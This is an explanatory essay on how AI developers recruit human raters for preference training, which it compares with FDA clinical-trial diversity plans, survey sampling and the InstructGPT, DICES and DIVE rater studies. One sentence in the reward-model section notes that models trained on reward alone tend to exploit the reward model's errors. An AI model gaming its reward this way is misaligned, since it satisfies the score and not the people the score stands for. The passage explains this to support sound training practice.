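# Representativeness Standards from Clinical Trials, Survey Sampling and Jury Selection as Templates for AI Rater Pools

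## How human raters train AI models, and three meanings of a representative pool

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgments. A company pays raters, also called annotators or labellers, to read two or more responses that a model has written to the same request and mark the better one. The company's rater pool is everyone it can assign to this work, and the record of their choices is called preference data. The company then trains the model further to produce responses that the raters would probably prefer. The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

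A small group of raters can in this way influence how a model answers millions of users, yet companies have no settled standard for choosing them. Other fields have faced a similar problem for longer. American drug regulators have developed enrolment goals for clinical trials, survey statisticians draw probability samples and weight the answers, and American courts must draw juries from a fair cross-section of the community. How far such rules could guide companies in recruiting raters depends on how raters' choices affect training and what the developer wants to use those choices for.

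### From a choice to a training signal

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on sample answers that people have written, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Good sample answers are expensive, and qualities like tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

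In their running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the rater prefers that answer. The training data includes the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason, which could be the correct name, the advice or simply the fuller reply.

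From many such records developers train a reward model. They usually take a copy of the language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number, r, the predicted quality of an answer to a given prompt. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links these numbers to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A reward score therefore has meaning only in relation to the raters' comparisons used to train the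 model.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because training on the score alone tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's errors. If the starting model gives answer A with probability p₀(A) and the reward model scores it r(A), the ideal result is a model that gives A with probability proportional to p₀(A) × e^(r(A)/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

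That expression also opens a shortcut. Solved for the reward, it gives r(A) = τ × log(p(A)/p₀(A)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards, so developers can put the log-ratios where the rewards stood:

r(A) − r(B) = τ × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this substitution to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It is simpler to run but relies on the same comparisons and the same formula.

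By either route, the make-up of the pool affects training from the first step. Liu and colleagues note that the standard formula treats all raters as if they shared one set of preferences, and that when they do not, the estimated rewards can be biased and the resulting model can be a poor match for the people it is meant to serve. Suppose 70 per cent of a pool prefers answer A and 30 per cent prefers B. The best-fitting gap in reward is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With τ at 0.1, a starting model that gave the two answers equally often would, at the ideal end point of training, give A about 4,800 times as often as B, and the minority's preference would almost disappear from the output. If the company had recruited elsewhere and found a 45 to 55 split, the model would instead give B about seven times as often as A. These figures are only illustrative, because real training stops short of the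 ideal end point and one reward model has to cover many prompts at once, but they show how a modest change in the pool could produce a large change in the model.

### The raters behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of one OpenAI rater pool. The company used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The result helped make RLHF a standard part of building chatbots.

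The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model produced several times as many comparisons. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. They kept the group small so they could stay in close touch with contractors who did the work full time.

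Candidates had to pass a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
- They ranked model responses by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

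The researchers applied soft cut-offs of 75 per cent agreement and a writing grade of 6. They wanted raters who could between them recognise offence to many different groups, but said that for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic criteria. The last question therefore asked candidates what they knew about, as a substitute for asking who they were. Any standard that sets quotas for raters by race or sex would have to deal with the same legal obstacle.

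A voluntary, anonymous survey of the pool drew 19 replies, fewer than half of the contractors. OpenAI had run a similar survey two years earlier, while using RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). That survey drew 21 replies.

| | Summarisation study, 2020 (21 replies) | InstructGPT, 2022 (19 replies) |
|---|---|---|
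| Female | 61.9% | 44.4% |
| White | 42.9% | 31.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 23.8% | 52.6% |
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | none | 22% |
| Undergraduate degree or higher | 85.2% | 89.4% |
| Oldest age band with a respondent | 50–59 | 55–64 |

Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in either column, so the differences between the years mean little. The similarities between the two groups are more informative. Nearly all the respondents had degrees, none were 65 or older, and many came from the Philippines, where much online piecework is done in English.

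The InstructGPT raters agreed on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Ouyang and colleagues hired further raters, who had produced none of the training data, to test whether the model had learned only the original raters' preferences. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. The team also split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data 69.6 per cent of the time, and of raters in it 72.4 per cent.

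The held-out raters came from the same two vendors as the others, so the test shows only that the model suited more people of the kind OpenAI had already hired. It could not show whether retired people, or people who speak little English, would have chosen the same answers. The researchers acknowledged that their raters were clearly not representative of everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. They also doubted that a model should always match the average rater's preferences. They suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

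The held-out raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters did. The two groups may not have judged equally difficult comparisons, but there is no sign in these figures that screening made raters more consistent. In the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues kept only raters who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and they dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. Their raters eventually matched the researchers' choices 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers matched one another's only 73 per cent of the time. Filtering further, by removing the data of raters who agreed with the researchers less, also failed to improve the reward model. However, combining three raters' votes on the same comparison raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to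 77 per cent. On this evidence, a developer who wants cleaner data may gain more from asking several people than from filtering out those who disagree.

### What laboratories disclose about their pools

Outsiders know much less about the pools behind current models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information that a developer could publish. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 41. The team had rewritten most of the indicators and made several stricter, which may explain part of the fall. Thirty-four indicators concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. IBM earned all 34 of these points, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

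One of the 34 deals directly with the people who produce data. It covers how the company pays them, where they are and what protections they have, but not their age, education or politics, or how the company selected them. A developer could therefore earn the point without showing whether its raters resemble its users. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most developers stayed opaque from one edition to the next.

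Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers commonly buy this data from vendors, who recruit and manage the raters and deliver comparisons in weekly batches. A contract of about $500,000, small by the industry's standards, might run for six weeks. The developer may therefore know little about who the raters were. Developers also use AI models as judges instead of people, and according to Lambert the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. As the share of AI judgments grows, the composition of the human pool matters less directly, and more depends on who wrote the AI judge's instructions.

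Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to use training data that is "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Developers must also manage annotation and labelling, but the article does not define "representative" for the people who do this work. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

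### Three meanings of "representative"

People who call for a representative pool can have quite different things in mind, and a pool that meets one demand can fail another.

Some people want a representative pool to have enough raters from each group to detect a difference between groups. Suppose that 50 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another would find a response offensive. If each rater gives one judgment, a study needs roughly 390 raters from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That number doesn't depend on a group's share of the population, so a minority that makes up 2 per cent of a chatbot's users needs as many raters as the majority.

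Others want a sample that lets them estimate what a whole population thinks, so each group's share of the sample matters. A pool of 1,000 that mirrors the users has about 20 members of the 2 per cent minority, which is the right share for estimating overall opinion but far too few people for a separate estimate of the minority's. A pool with equal numbers from every group is better for separate estimates but distorts the overall one, unless somebody weights the answers back to the true proportions. Even a pool with the right proportions can mislead, because freelancers who sign up for rating work may think differently from other people of the same age, sex and country. A small pool also makes estimates imprecise. Even if OpenAI had drawn its 40 raters at random from all of its users, an estimate of the share who preferred one answer could easily have been off by 15 percentage points.

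"Representative" can also describe how a pool is chosen. In this sense, a pool represents a community if the community's members had a fair chance of being selected, whoever ends up in it. A lottery that picks twelve people from equal numbers of men and women will select nine or more of one sex about one time in seven, and it is still fair when it does. If a company instead hand-picked six men and six women who all shared its researchers' opinions, the panel would be balanced by sex, but most of the community would have had no chance to join it.

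The InstructGPT pool met none of these requirements. Only two respondents to its survey were of African descent, too few for any comparison between groups. The pool did not mirror OpenAI's customers or the wider public, and people could join only through two vendors and by passing a test of agreement with the company's staff.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether that was a defect depends on what the ratings are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play and argues that developers rarely say which they intend.

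In the role of *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to defer to a rater who answers differently. In the role of *evidence*, raters tell the designers something they do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is safe, or a community's belief, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence make a factual mistake. In the role of *authority*, raters settle a question because they have the standing to do so. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks they are wrong.

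Extension does not require a representative pool, because the developer wants to measure the opinion of a few designers. A cross-section of the population, however carefully drawn, would predict the designers' choices less well than people who resemble them, and every sincere disagreement with the designers would enter the data as an error. Coyne calls worries about representation "misplaced" for this role and expects an extension pool to lean toward people who are demographically similar to the designers. A hiring test that rewards agreement with the researchers is therefore sensible for this role.

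InstructGPT was largely a project of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they decided difficult cases in a chat room they shared with the raters. Stiennon and colleagues likewise defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good. If the goal is to reproduce the researchers' judgment, the narrowness of both rater pools was not a flaw in the method.

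This defence does not remove the need for a representative sample in every case. Designers may want their model to follow the community's sense of what is offensive, and raters who faithfully extend that wish must report the community's views. The defence also leaves open whether a handful of employees ought to decide how a widely used system behaves. Coyne grants that extension risks elitism and paternalism, though it keeps responsibility for the outcome clearly with the company. A company can also misdescribe the role its raters play. If it tells the public that a diverse group of people shaped its model, but has dismissed those who disagreed with its staff, it appears to share a responsibility that it has kept.

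InstructGPT mixed these roles. Its screening question about cultural groups makes sense only if raters provide evidence about things the researchers do not know. Its written instructions told raters to check that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not say whose standards to apply. Coyne suspects that this kind of vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree, since some may be guessing at company policy while others give their own opinion.

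When raters supply evidence, the right pool depends on what the evidence is about. Questions of fact call for expertise. Questions about harm often call for a wide range of people, since those exposed to a harm may notice it when others do not. For this purpose, Coyne distinguishes a *diverse* pool, which contains many relevant differences, from a *representative* one, which roughly matches the population's proportions. Questions about what a community thinks call for a representative pool, and they also change how a developer should interpret disagreement. If every rater is trying to reproduce one team's opinion, 73 per cent agreement is a sign of noise. If the raters are reporting the views of a divided public, the other 27 per cent is part of the finding, and screening it out damages the data.

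A rater pool must meet the strictest conditions if it is to have authority. No single freelancer has the right to decide how a chatbot treats other people. Coyne argues that a group could gain some authority to do so if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. One objection is that raters cannot hold power independent of the company, because they work for it and it picks the questions and can end the exercise. Coyne replies that governments create agencies at arm's length and then submit to their decisions. The comparison works only if the company gives the raters similar independence. Neither of OpenAI's early projects would have qualified, since the researchers trained the raters toward the researchers' own judgments and corrected them along the way.

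Since a chatbot has to handle all these kinds of question, Coyne recommends that developers split the rating work by subject instead of sending everything to one pool. The designers can follow their own taste on whether the model sounds excited or neutral. People with relevant knowledge would judge medical accuracy, and a sample of the community would judge offensiveness. A body with democratic standing would settle political disputes, such as whether a model should state who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. Separate pools would cost more to run, and the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each when their verdicts conflict, for instance when many people find an accurate answer offensive.

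## Enrolment goals for clinical trials: the FDA's diversity action plans

A medicine can work well in trial participants but less well in some later patients. Kidneys usually clear drugs more slowly in old age, for example, and genetic variants that change how the body breaks down a drug are more common in some populations than in others. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress has tried for more than three decades to widen the range of people in the trials that supply this evidence.

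Wicks and Javitt (2025), in *Clinical Research Representation*, trace these efforts to a 1993 law on research funded by the National Institutes of Health. It required the agency to include women and members of minority groups, and to have trials designed to allow a "valid analysis" of whether a treatment affects those groups differently. At about the same time, the FDA ended its policy of excluding women who could become pregnant from early drug trials. Laws passed in 1997, 2012 and 2017 directed the FDA to write guidance on inclusion or to investigate who was taking part. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 (FDORA) placed a duty on the companies themselves.

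### What the law requires

Section 3601 of FDORA requires sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to send the FDA a diversity action plan for certain trials. The plan must state the sponsor's enrolment goals, the reasons for them and how the sponsor intends to meet them. Section 3602 required the FDA to issue guidance on what a plan should contain, including goals broken down by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. The agency published a draft, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations*, in June 2024.

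For drugs, the duty covers phase 3 trials, the large late-stage studies that usually decide whether a drug reaches the market, and other pivotal studies where appropriate. It leaves out studies that only measure how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream. The law's wording on medical devices is broader, but the FDA wants plans only for device studies that are meant to provide definitive evidence of safety and effectiveness. A drug sponsor must submit its plan by the time it submits the trial protocol, so it must set its goals before it knows who will volunteer.

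The FDA may waive all or part of a plan if the known prevalence of the disease makes this necessary, if following a plan would be impracticable, or if a waiver would protect the public in a health emergency. It must answer a waiver request within 60 days. The FDA expects to grant waivers rarely. A disease that mostly affects one group would not normally qualify, and the sponsor would instead explain in the plan why the patients are so alike.

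The law is less definite about what happens when a sponsor misses its goals. It does not let the FDA order further studies after approval on that ground, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Required Under US Funding Bill*. But sponsors who do not follow a plan might face a public hearing before an advisory committee or have to commit to a study after approval, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Waivers Will Be 'Very Rare'*. Section 3604 of FDORA, printed in the US Code on govinfo, requires the FDA to send Congress a public report each year on whether trials met their goals and what reasons sponsors gave for falling short. The report gives only aggregate figures, so readers might not be able to tell which companies missed their goals.

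### How a sponsor sets its goals

The draft bases enrolment goals on the intended-use population, the people in the United States who would receive the product if the FDA approved it. Sponsors should estimate how the disease is distributed across that population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, using patient registries, health surveys or published research, and use those shares to guide their goals. The resulting goals can differ greatly from census shares. If a group makes up 13 per cent of the country but 30 per cent of the people with a disease, the goal for a drug against that disease would be about 30 per cent.

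The FDA offers substitutes when a company lacks demographic data on the patients it needs to enrol. A company testing a drug for a rare genetic subtype of bile duct cancer can use figures for bile duct cancer as a whole if it has none for the subtype. For a vaccine intended for general use, a company can base its enrolment goals on the census. It can do the same for a disease without good demographic data, though the census is then only a guess about the patients.

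The goals apply to a whole trial, including its foreign sites, but are based on the American intended-use population. A sponsor running several trials of one drug may also spread the goals across them. If a group makes up 13 per cent of patients, a sponsor could meet a proportional goal with two 1,000-person trials, one with 5 per cent of its participants from that group and the other with 21 per cent. The FDA acknowledges that American categories of race and ethnicity may have no clear equivalent in other countries, which makes goals for foreign sites hard to define.

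Sponsors can also set an enrolment goal above a group's share of the patients. The FDA recommends considering this when a group may respond differently to the product and the trial needs more of its members to find out. The sponsor must give its reasons, with any evidence about how the drug moves through the body or acts on it in different people. For devices, the reason may be a physical trait such as skin pigmentation, which device makers should consider when setting goals because it can affect some sensors.

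The last part of the plan covers recruitment. The FDA suggests putting trial sites where under-represented patients live, paying for transport, offering flexible hours and language help, and dropping unnecessary exclusion criteria. Sponsors should also say how often they will compare enrolment with the goals and what they will do if it falls behind. Most plans should fit within ten pages, and the FDA encourages sponsors to publish the goals and the main recruitment measures.

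### Enough people to reflect a population, and enough to learn about a group

Researchers often measure proportional enrolment with the participation-to-prevalence ratio:

participation-to-prevalence ratio = group's share of trial participants ÷ group's share of people with the disease

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of trial participants equals its share of patients, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is half as large. In *Participation of Women in Clinical Trials Supporting FDA Approval of Cardiovascular Drugs* (2018), Scott and colleagues treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as adequate. The ratio for women was about 0.9 in trials for high blood pressure but only 0.5 to 0.6 in trials for heart failure. A headcount could have hidden this difference, because 40 per cent women may be proportional for one heart condition and well below proportional for another.

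A good ratio does not guarantee useful information about the group. Suppose that a group has 13 per cent of the patients and gets 130 places in a 1,000-person trial. If half of its members respond to treatment, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 130) ≈ 0.086

The sponsor can therefore estimate only that the group's response rate is between about 41 and 59 per cent. To estimate it to within 5 percentage points, the sponsor would need about 385 members of the group. It could reserve that many of the 1,000 places for them, or keep the proportions and recruit nearly 3,000 people in total.

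| Places for the group, out of 1,000 | Participation-to-prevalence ratio | Margin of error for the group | Margin of error for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.5 | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 130 | 1.0 | 8.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 385 | 3.0 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 3.8 | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |

Increasing the group's places from 130 to 385 narrows the margin of error on its estimate by 3.6 percentage points and widens the margin for everyone else by less than one point. But the larger share distorts the overall result. If 40 per cent of the group and 60 per cent of other patients respond, the true rate among all patients is 57.4 per cent, but the trial with 385 places would show about 52 per cent unless analysts weighted the results to match the real proportions.

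These margins are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if everyone in the trial received the drug. If 65 of the 130 receive it and 65 receive a placebo, the margin for the difference between them is about 17 points. The trial as a whole would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of about 9 points, but the group's benefit would have to be about 26 points smaller than other patients' for the trial to have the same chance of detecting that difference. A trial can therefore meet its goal by enrolling the group proportionally and still leave doctors with little idea of whether the drug works equally well for the group.

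### Does a trial need to be representative?

Some epidemiologists object to the goal itself. In *Why representativeness should be avoided* (2013), Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch argued that scientists generalise by learning how something works under controlled conditions and then reasoning about where the same mechanism will operate, rather than by extending the average of a representative sample to everyone else. Laboratory researchers, for example, do not look for mice that represent all mice. A narrow group of participants can help because it removes differences that would otherwise obscure the effect.

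The argument is stronger for drug trials because they are randomised. A trial assigns people to the drug or the placebo by chance, so if the difference between the two groups is too large to be luck, it must come from the drug, whoever the participants are. If the drug has the same effect in everyone, a trial of middle-aged male doctors would detect it.

Much depends on whether the effect is the same across groups. It was not for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Sjoding and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), compared the device's readings with blood tests in hospital patients. When the device showed an acceptable 92 to 96 per cent, the blood test revealed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7 per cent of cases among Black patients and 3.6 per cent among white patients. A study of white patients alone could have measured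 the device's accuracy in them correctly without revealing that it missed low oxygen more often in Black patients.

Such cases show the need for data on different groups, but they do not show that the groups should appear in proportion. Suppose a drug raises the response rate by 20 points in most patients but by only 5 points in the 13 per cent group. A trial that left the group out would report a benefit of 20 points. A proportional trial of 1,000 people would report about 18, the correct average for all patients, but it would have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting that the group benefits less. Rothman and colleagues similarly recommend enrolling roughly equal numbers at each age when researchers expect an effect to vary with age, since a proportional sample leaves some ages with too few people.

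Shah Ebrahim and George Davey Smith replied in *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?* (2013) that researchers need a representative sample to measure how common something is in a population. Rothman and colleagues accept this for opinion polls, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The FDA wants trial results that apply to the whole patient population, and it also wants to detect differences between groups. The first purpose favours proportional enrolment, while the second often requires enrolling more people from a small group than its share of patients. In its draft, the agency asks sponsors to justify any departure from proportion, which makes proportional enrolment the default even where it would reveal little about a small group.

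### A law still waiting for its guidance

FDORA remains law, but its central requirement has never taken effect. It applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, and the agency has published only the draft. The statutory deadline for the final version was 26 June 2025.

AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026) reports that the FDA took the draft off its website without notice or explanation in January 2025, days after President Donald Trump signed an executive order curtailing diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The agency did not formally withdraw the draft. On 11 February, a federal court in Washington issued a temporary order that led the FDA to restore the page, with a disclaimer about "gender ideology". Wicks and Javitt found that the draft appeared to be gone again by 10 June. The deadline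 passed later that month without a final version.

Accounts from 2026 conflict over whether the draft is back. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that the FDA had not restored it. In September the FDA's page for the draft was online, still labelled "Not for implementation" and carrying a notice about the court order. A record kept by The Front Room, an online catalogue of clinical regulations, may explain the conflict. It shows that in May the page was live but the link to the document returned an error. Whether or not the draft is back, no sponsor has to submit a plan, because the 180 days cannot begin without final guidance.

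In December 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on a related subject, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025). It revises a 2020 document that Congress had requested in the 2017 law, and it does not require a diversity action plan. The agency recommends that sponsors enrol people who resemble a drug's likely users in age, sex, race, ethnicity, place of residence, weight and other illnesses. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) points out that the word "diversity" has been removed but much of the earlier advice remains.

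They also criticise the agency for not explaining how it will distinguish real differences between groups from chance. This omission is serious because, even if a drug works equally well in everyone, a sponsor that runs ten independent comparisons between groups, each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

Some members of Congress still want the FDA to implement the FDORA requirement. In its report on the FDA's 2027 funding bill, published on 1 May 2026, the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee directed the agency to continue implementing the law on diversity action plans. The House passed the bill on 4 June. In July, AJMC described this as pressure from Republicans to enforce the requirement while keeping it separate from the politics of diversity programmes. Newberger and colleagues explain that directions in a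 committee report are not legally binding, although agencies generally follow them. In any case, the FDA could not enforce the requirement until it finished the guidance.

### Have such policies changed who takes part?

Nobody can yet measure the effect of a mandatory plan, because no sponsor has had to write one. The FDA's device centre received 24 voluntary plans in 2024, according to Medtech Insight's *CDRH Report*, and Newberger and colleagues report that some sponsors have kept submitting them since the agency first removed the draft. Companies that volunteer may already recruit more widely than others, so even good results from their trials would be weak evidence that a general requirement works.

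The longer record of earlier policies is discouraging. In the 1993 law, Congress asked for a valid analysis of differences between groups. Geller and colleagues tested the law in *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (2018), a review of 142 federally funded trials published in 2015. Among the 107 trials open to both sexes, the median share of women was 46 per cent, but only 26 per cent of the trials reported any outcome by sex or took sex into account in the analysis. Only 13 per cent of all the trials analysed or reported outcomes by race or ethnicity. The researchers found no significant improvement over trials published in 2004 and 2009.

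The FDA's own earlier efforts may have done no better for Black patients. In a 2024 letter urging the agency to act, House Energy and Commerce Democrats cited a report that found a decline in Black participation over the previous decade. Such trends cannot isolate the effect of a policy, because the diseases studied and the countries hosting trials also change, but they do show that years of official encouragement were not enough to produce a steady rise.

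Sponsors can change the make-up of a trial while it is still recruiting. In September 2020, Moderna slowed recruitment for its Covid-19 vaccine trial to bring in more participants from minority groups. The finished trial had about 30,000 participants, of whom roughly 10 per cent were Black and 20 per cent Hispanic. This is weak evidence about ordinary practice because it was one trial during a pandemic, with enormous public attention and money behind it. It does support the FDA's advice to check enrolment against the goals early enough to act on a shortfall.

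Regulators can also refuse to approve a drug partly because its trial data are unrepresentative. AgencyIQ's *How FDA is already requiring companies to study the safety and effectiveness* describes a case in which the FDA sent a response letter, its formal notice that it will not approve an application as it stands, to a company whose trial data came from China. One of the agency's concerns was that the data did not reflect the Americans the drug was meant to treat. A company that risks rejection has a much stronger reason to change its recruitment than one that only has to explain a shortfall in an annual report.

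### What a developer could borrow

An AI developer could adopt the written plan with few changes. Before recruiting, it would name the people its model is meant to serve, set goals for the rater pool, justify them and say how it would recruit. Suppose a company is building an assistant to explain medical bills to Americans aged 65 and over. None of the raters who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey was that old, so a pool like theirs would have a participation ratio of zero for the intended users. Writing a plan would expose the problem before the company paid for any preference data.

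In the plan, the developer would also have to choose between recruiting groups proportionally and recruiting enough people from each group to compare them. Some rater studies recruit equal numbers from every group to allow such comparisons. Stating the planned comparisons in advance would limit the false positives that are a problem in drug trials. The margins of error for drug trials also apply to raters. Collecting a hundred judgments from each of 130 raters would reveal far more about those 130 people but would not make them a larger sample of their group.

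Some of the FDA's recruitment advice could help a developer subject to the legal ban on hiring by demographic group that OpenAI's researchers reported. The FDA's draft relies on goals, and most of its suggestions change who hears about a trial and who can afford to join. A developer could likewise use vendors in more places, offer work in more languages and at more hours, and reconsider screening tests that exclude people without improving the data. With comparisons arriving in weekly batches, the developer could check the pool's make-up against its goals in time to adjust.

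Choosing the reference population is harder. Drug sponsors have disease registries, and they know which country's patients count because the FDA regulates the American market. The developer of a general chatbot may have users in a hundred countries and little reliable information about their age, education or ethnicity. The FDA's fallback, the national census, does not help much when users live in many countries. Racial categories designed for the United States would also be poorly suited to a pool with many raters in the Philippines or Bangladesh.

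A deeper difference is what participants contribute. A trial measures what a drug does to the person who takes it, so a 30-year-old volunteer cannot supply data on how an 80-year-old's kidneys will handle the drug. A rater judges a piece of text that will mostly affect other people. A competent 30-year-old can check whether an answer gives an 80-year-old the right dose, but is a less reliable judge of whether 80-year-olds would find the answer condescending. A plan that followed Coyne's advice to split rating work by subject would therefore need separate goals for each subject.

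For the same reason, the argument against representative trials justifies narrow rater pools only for some tasks. Rothman and colleagues can defend a narrow sample when the same mechanism operates in everyone, and a narrow pool of experts is just as defensible for checking facts. But a developer who wants to know how many people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one is running something close to an opinion poll, and both sides of the dispute agree that polls need representative samples.

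The intended-use population can also be the wrong group to represent. If landlords use a chatbot to write to their tenants, a pool that perfectly matched the users would contain landlords and perhaps no tenants, even though the letters affect tenants too. A medicine's risks and benefits usually fall mostly on the patients who take it, so this problem is seldom as serious for drug regulators. A plan for a rater pool would need a separate entry for people who are affected by the model but never use it.

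Recruitment goals also don't specify what a developer should do when groups disagree. FDA rules require a drug application to present safety and effectiveness by sex, race and age and to identify any group that needs a different dose, so doctors can treat patients differently. A standard reward model has one set of scores for everyone, so training can still almost eliminate the answers a minority prefers. For the minority to benefit much from being included, even a developer that met its recruitment goals would have to report results for each group separately or adapt the model to different users.

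FDORA's requirement for diversity action plans was delayed because Congress made it depend on a document that the FDA had to finish, and the FDA missed the deadline. A law requiring similar plans for rater pools could avoid such a delay by setting the date on which the duty begins and listing the minimum contents of a plan in the statute itself.

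## Safety raters recruited in balanced groups: the DICES and DIVE datasets

Google-led teams built two public datasets, DICES and DIVE, that record raters' opinions of AI outputs and their demographic details. The researchers aimed for similar numbers of raters from each demographic group, rather than recruiting in proportion to the population, so that they could detect disagreements about safety. Some drug trials similarly enrol extra patients from a small group.

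### DICES: chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The larger set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. The smaller set, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, and every rater judged all of them. The team aimed to recruit 120 Americans for the smaller set, with 10 in each combination of three age groups (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White).

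Recruitment missed that target. Of the 123 raters, 56 belonged to Gen Z and only 31 to the oldest group, and 16 were multiracial, a category the plan did not include. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A "yes" to any question made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The median conversation took two minutes to rate, so each person did roughly 12 hours of work.

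The team then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women, so the final pool of 104 was less balanced by gender than the original. A project that needs equal cells would have to recruit spare raters or replace those it removes.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both sets together in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* and listed unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as another warning sign. This test is risky in a dataset about disagreement, because a careful rater with a minority view could fail it. The team inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone.

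In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and the raters' majority label differed from theirs on 34 per cent. In nearly all of these cases the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", so the more diverse pool was less strict than the experts, at least by majority vote.

### DIVE: generated images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended the design to text-to-image models. They took 1,000 prompts and the resulting images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image, and the team favoured images on which those raters had disagreed. The set contains 450 examples of possible bias, 300 of sexual content and 250 of violence.

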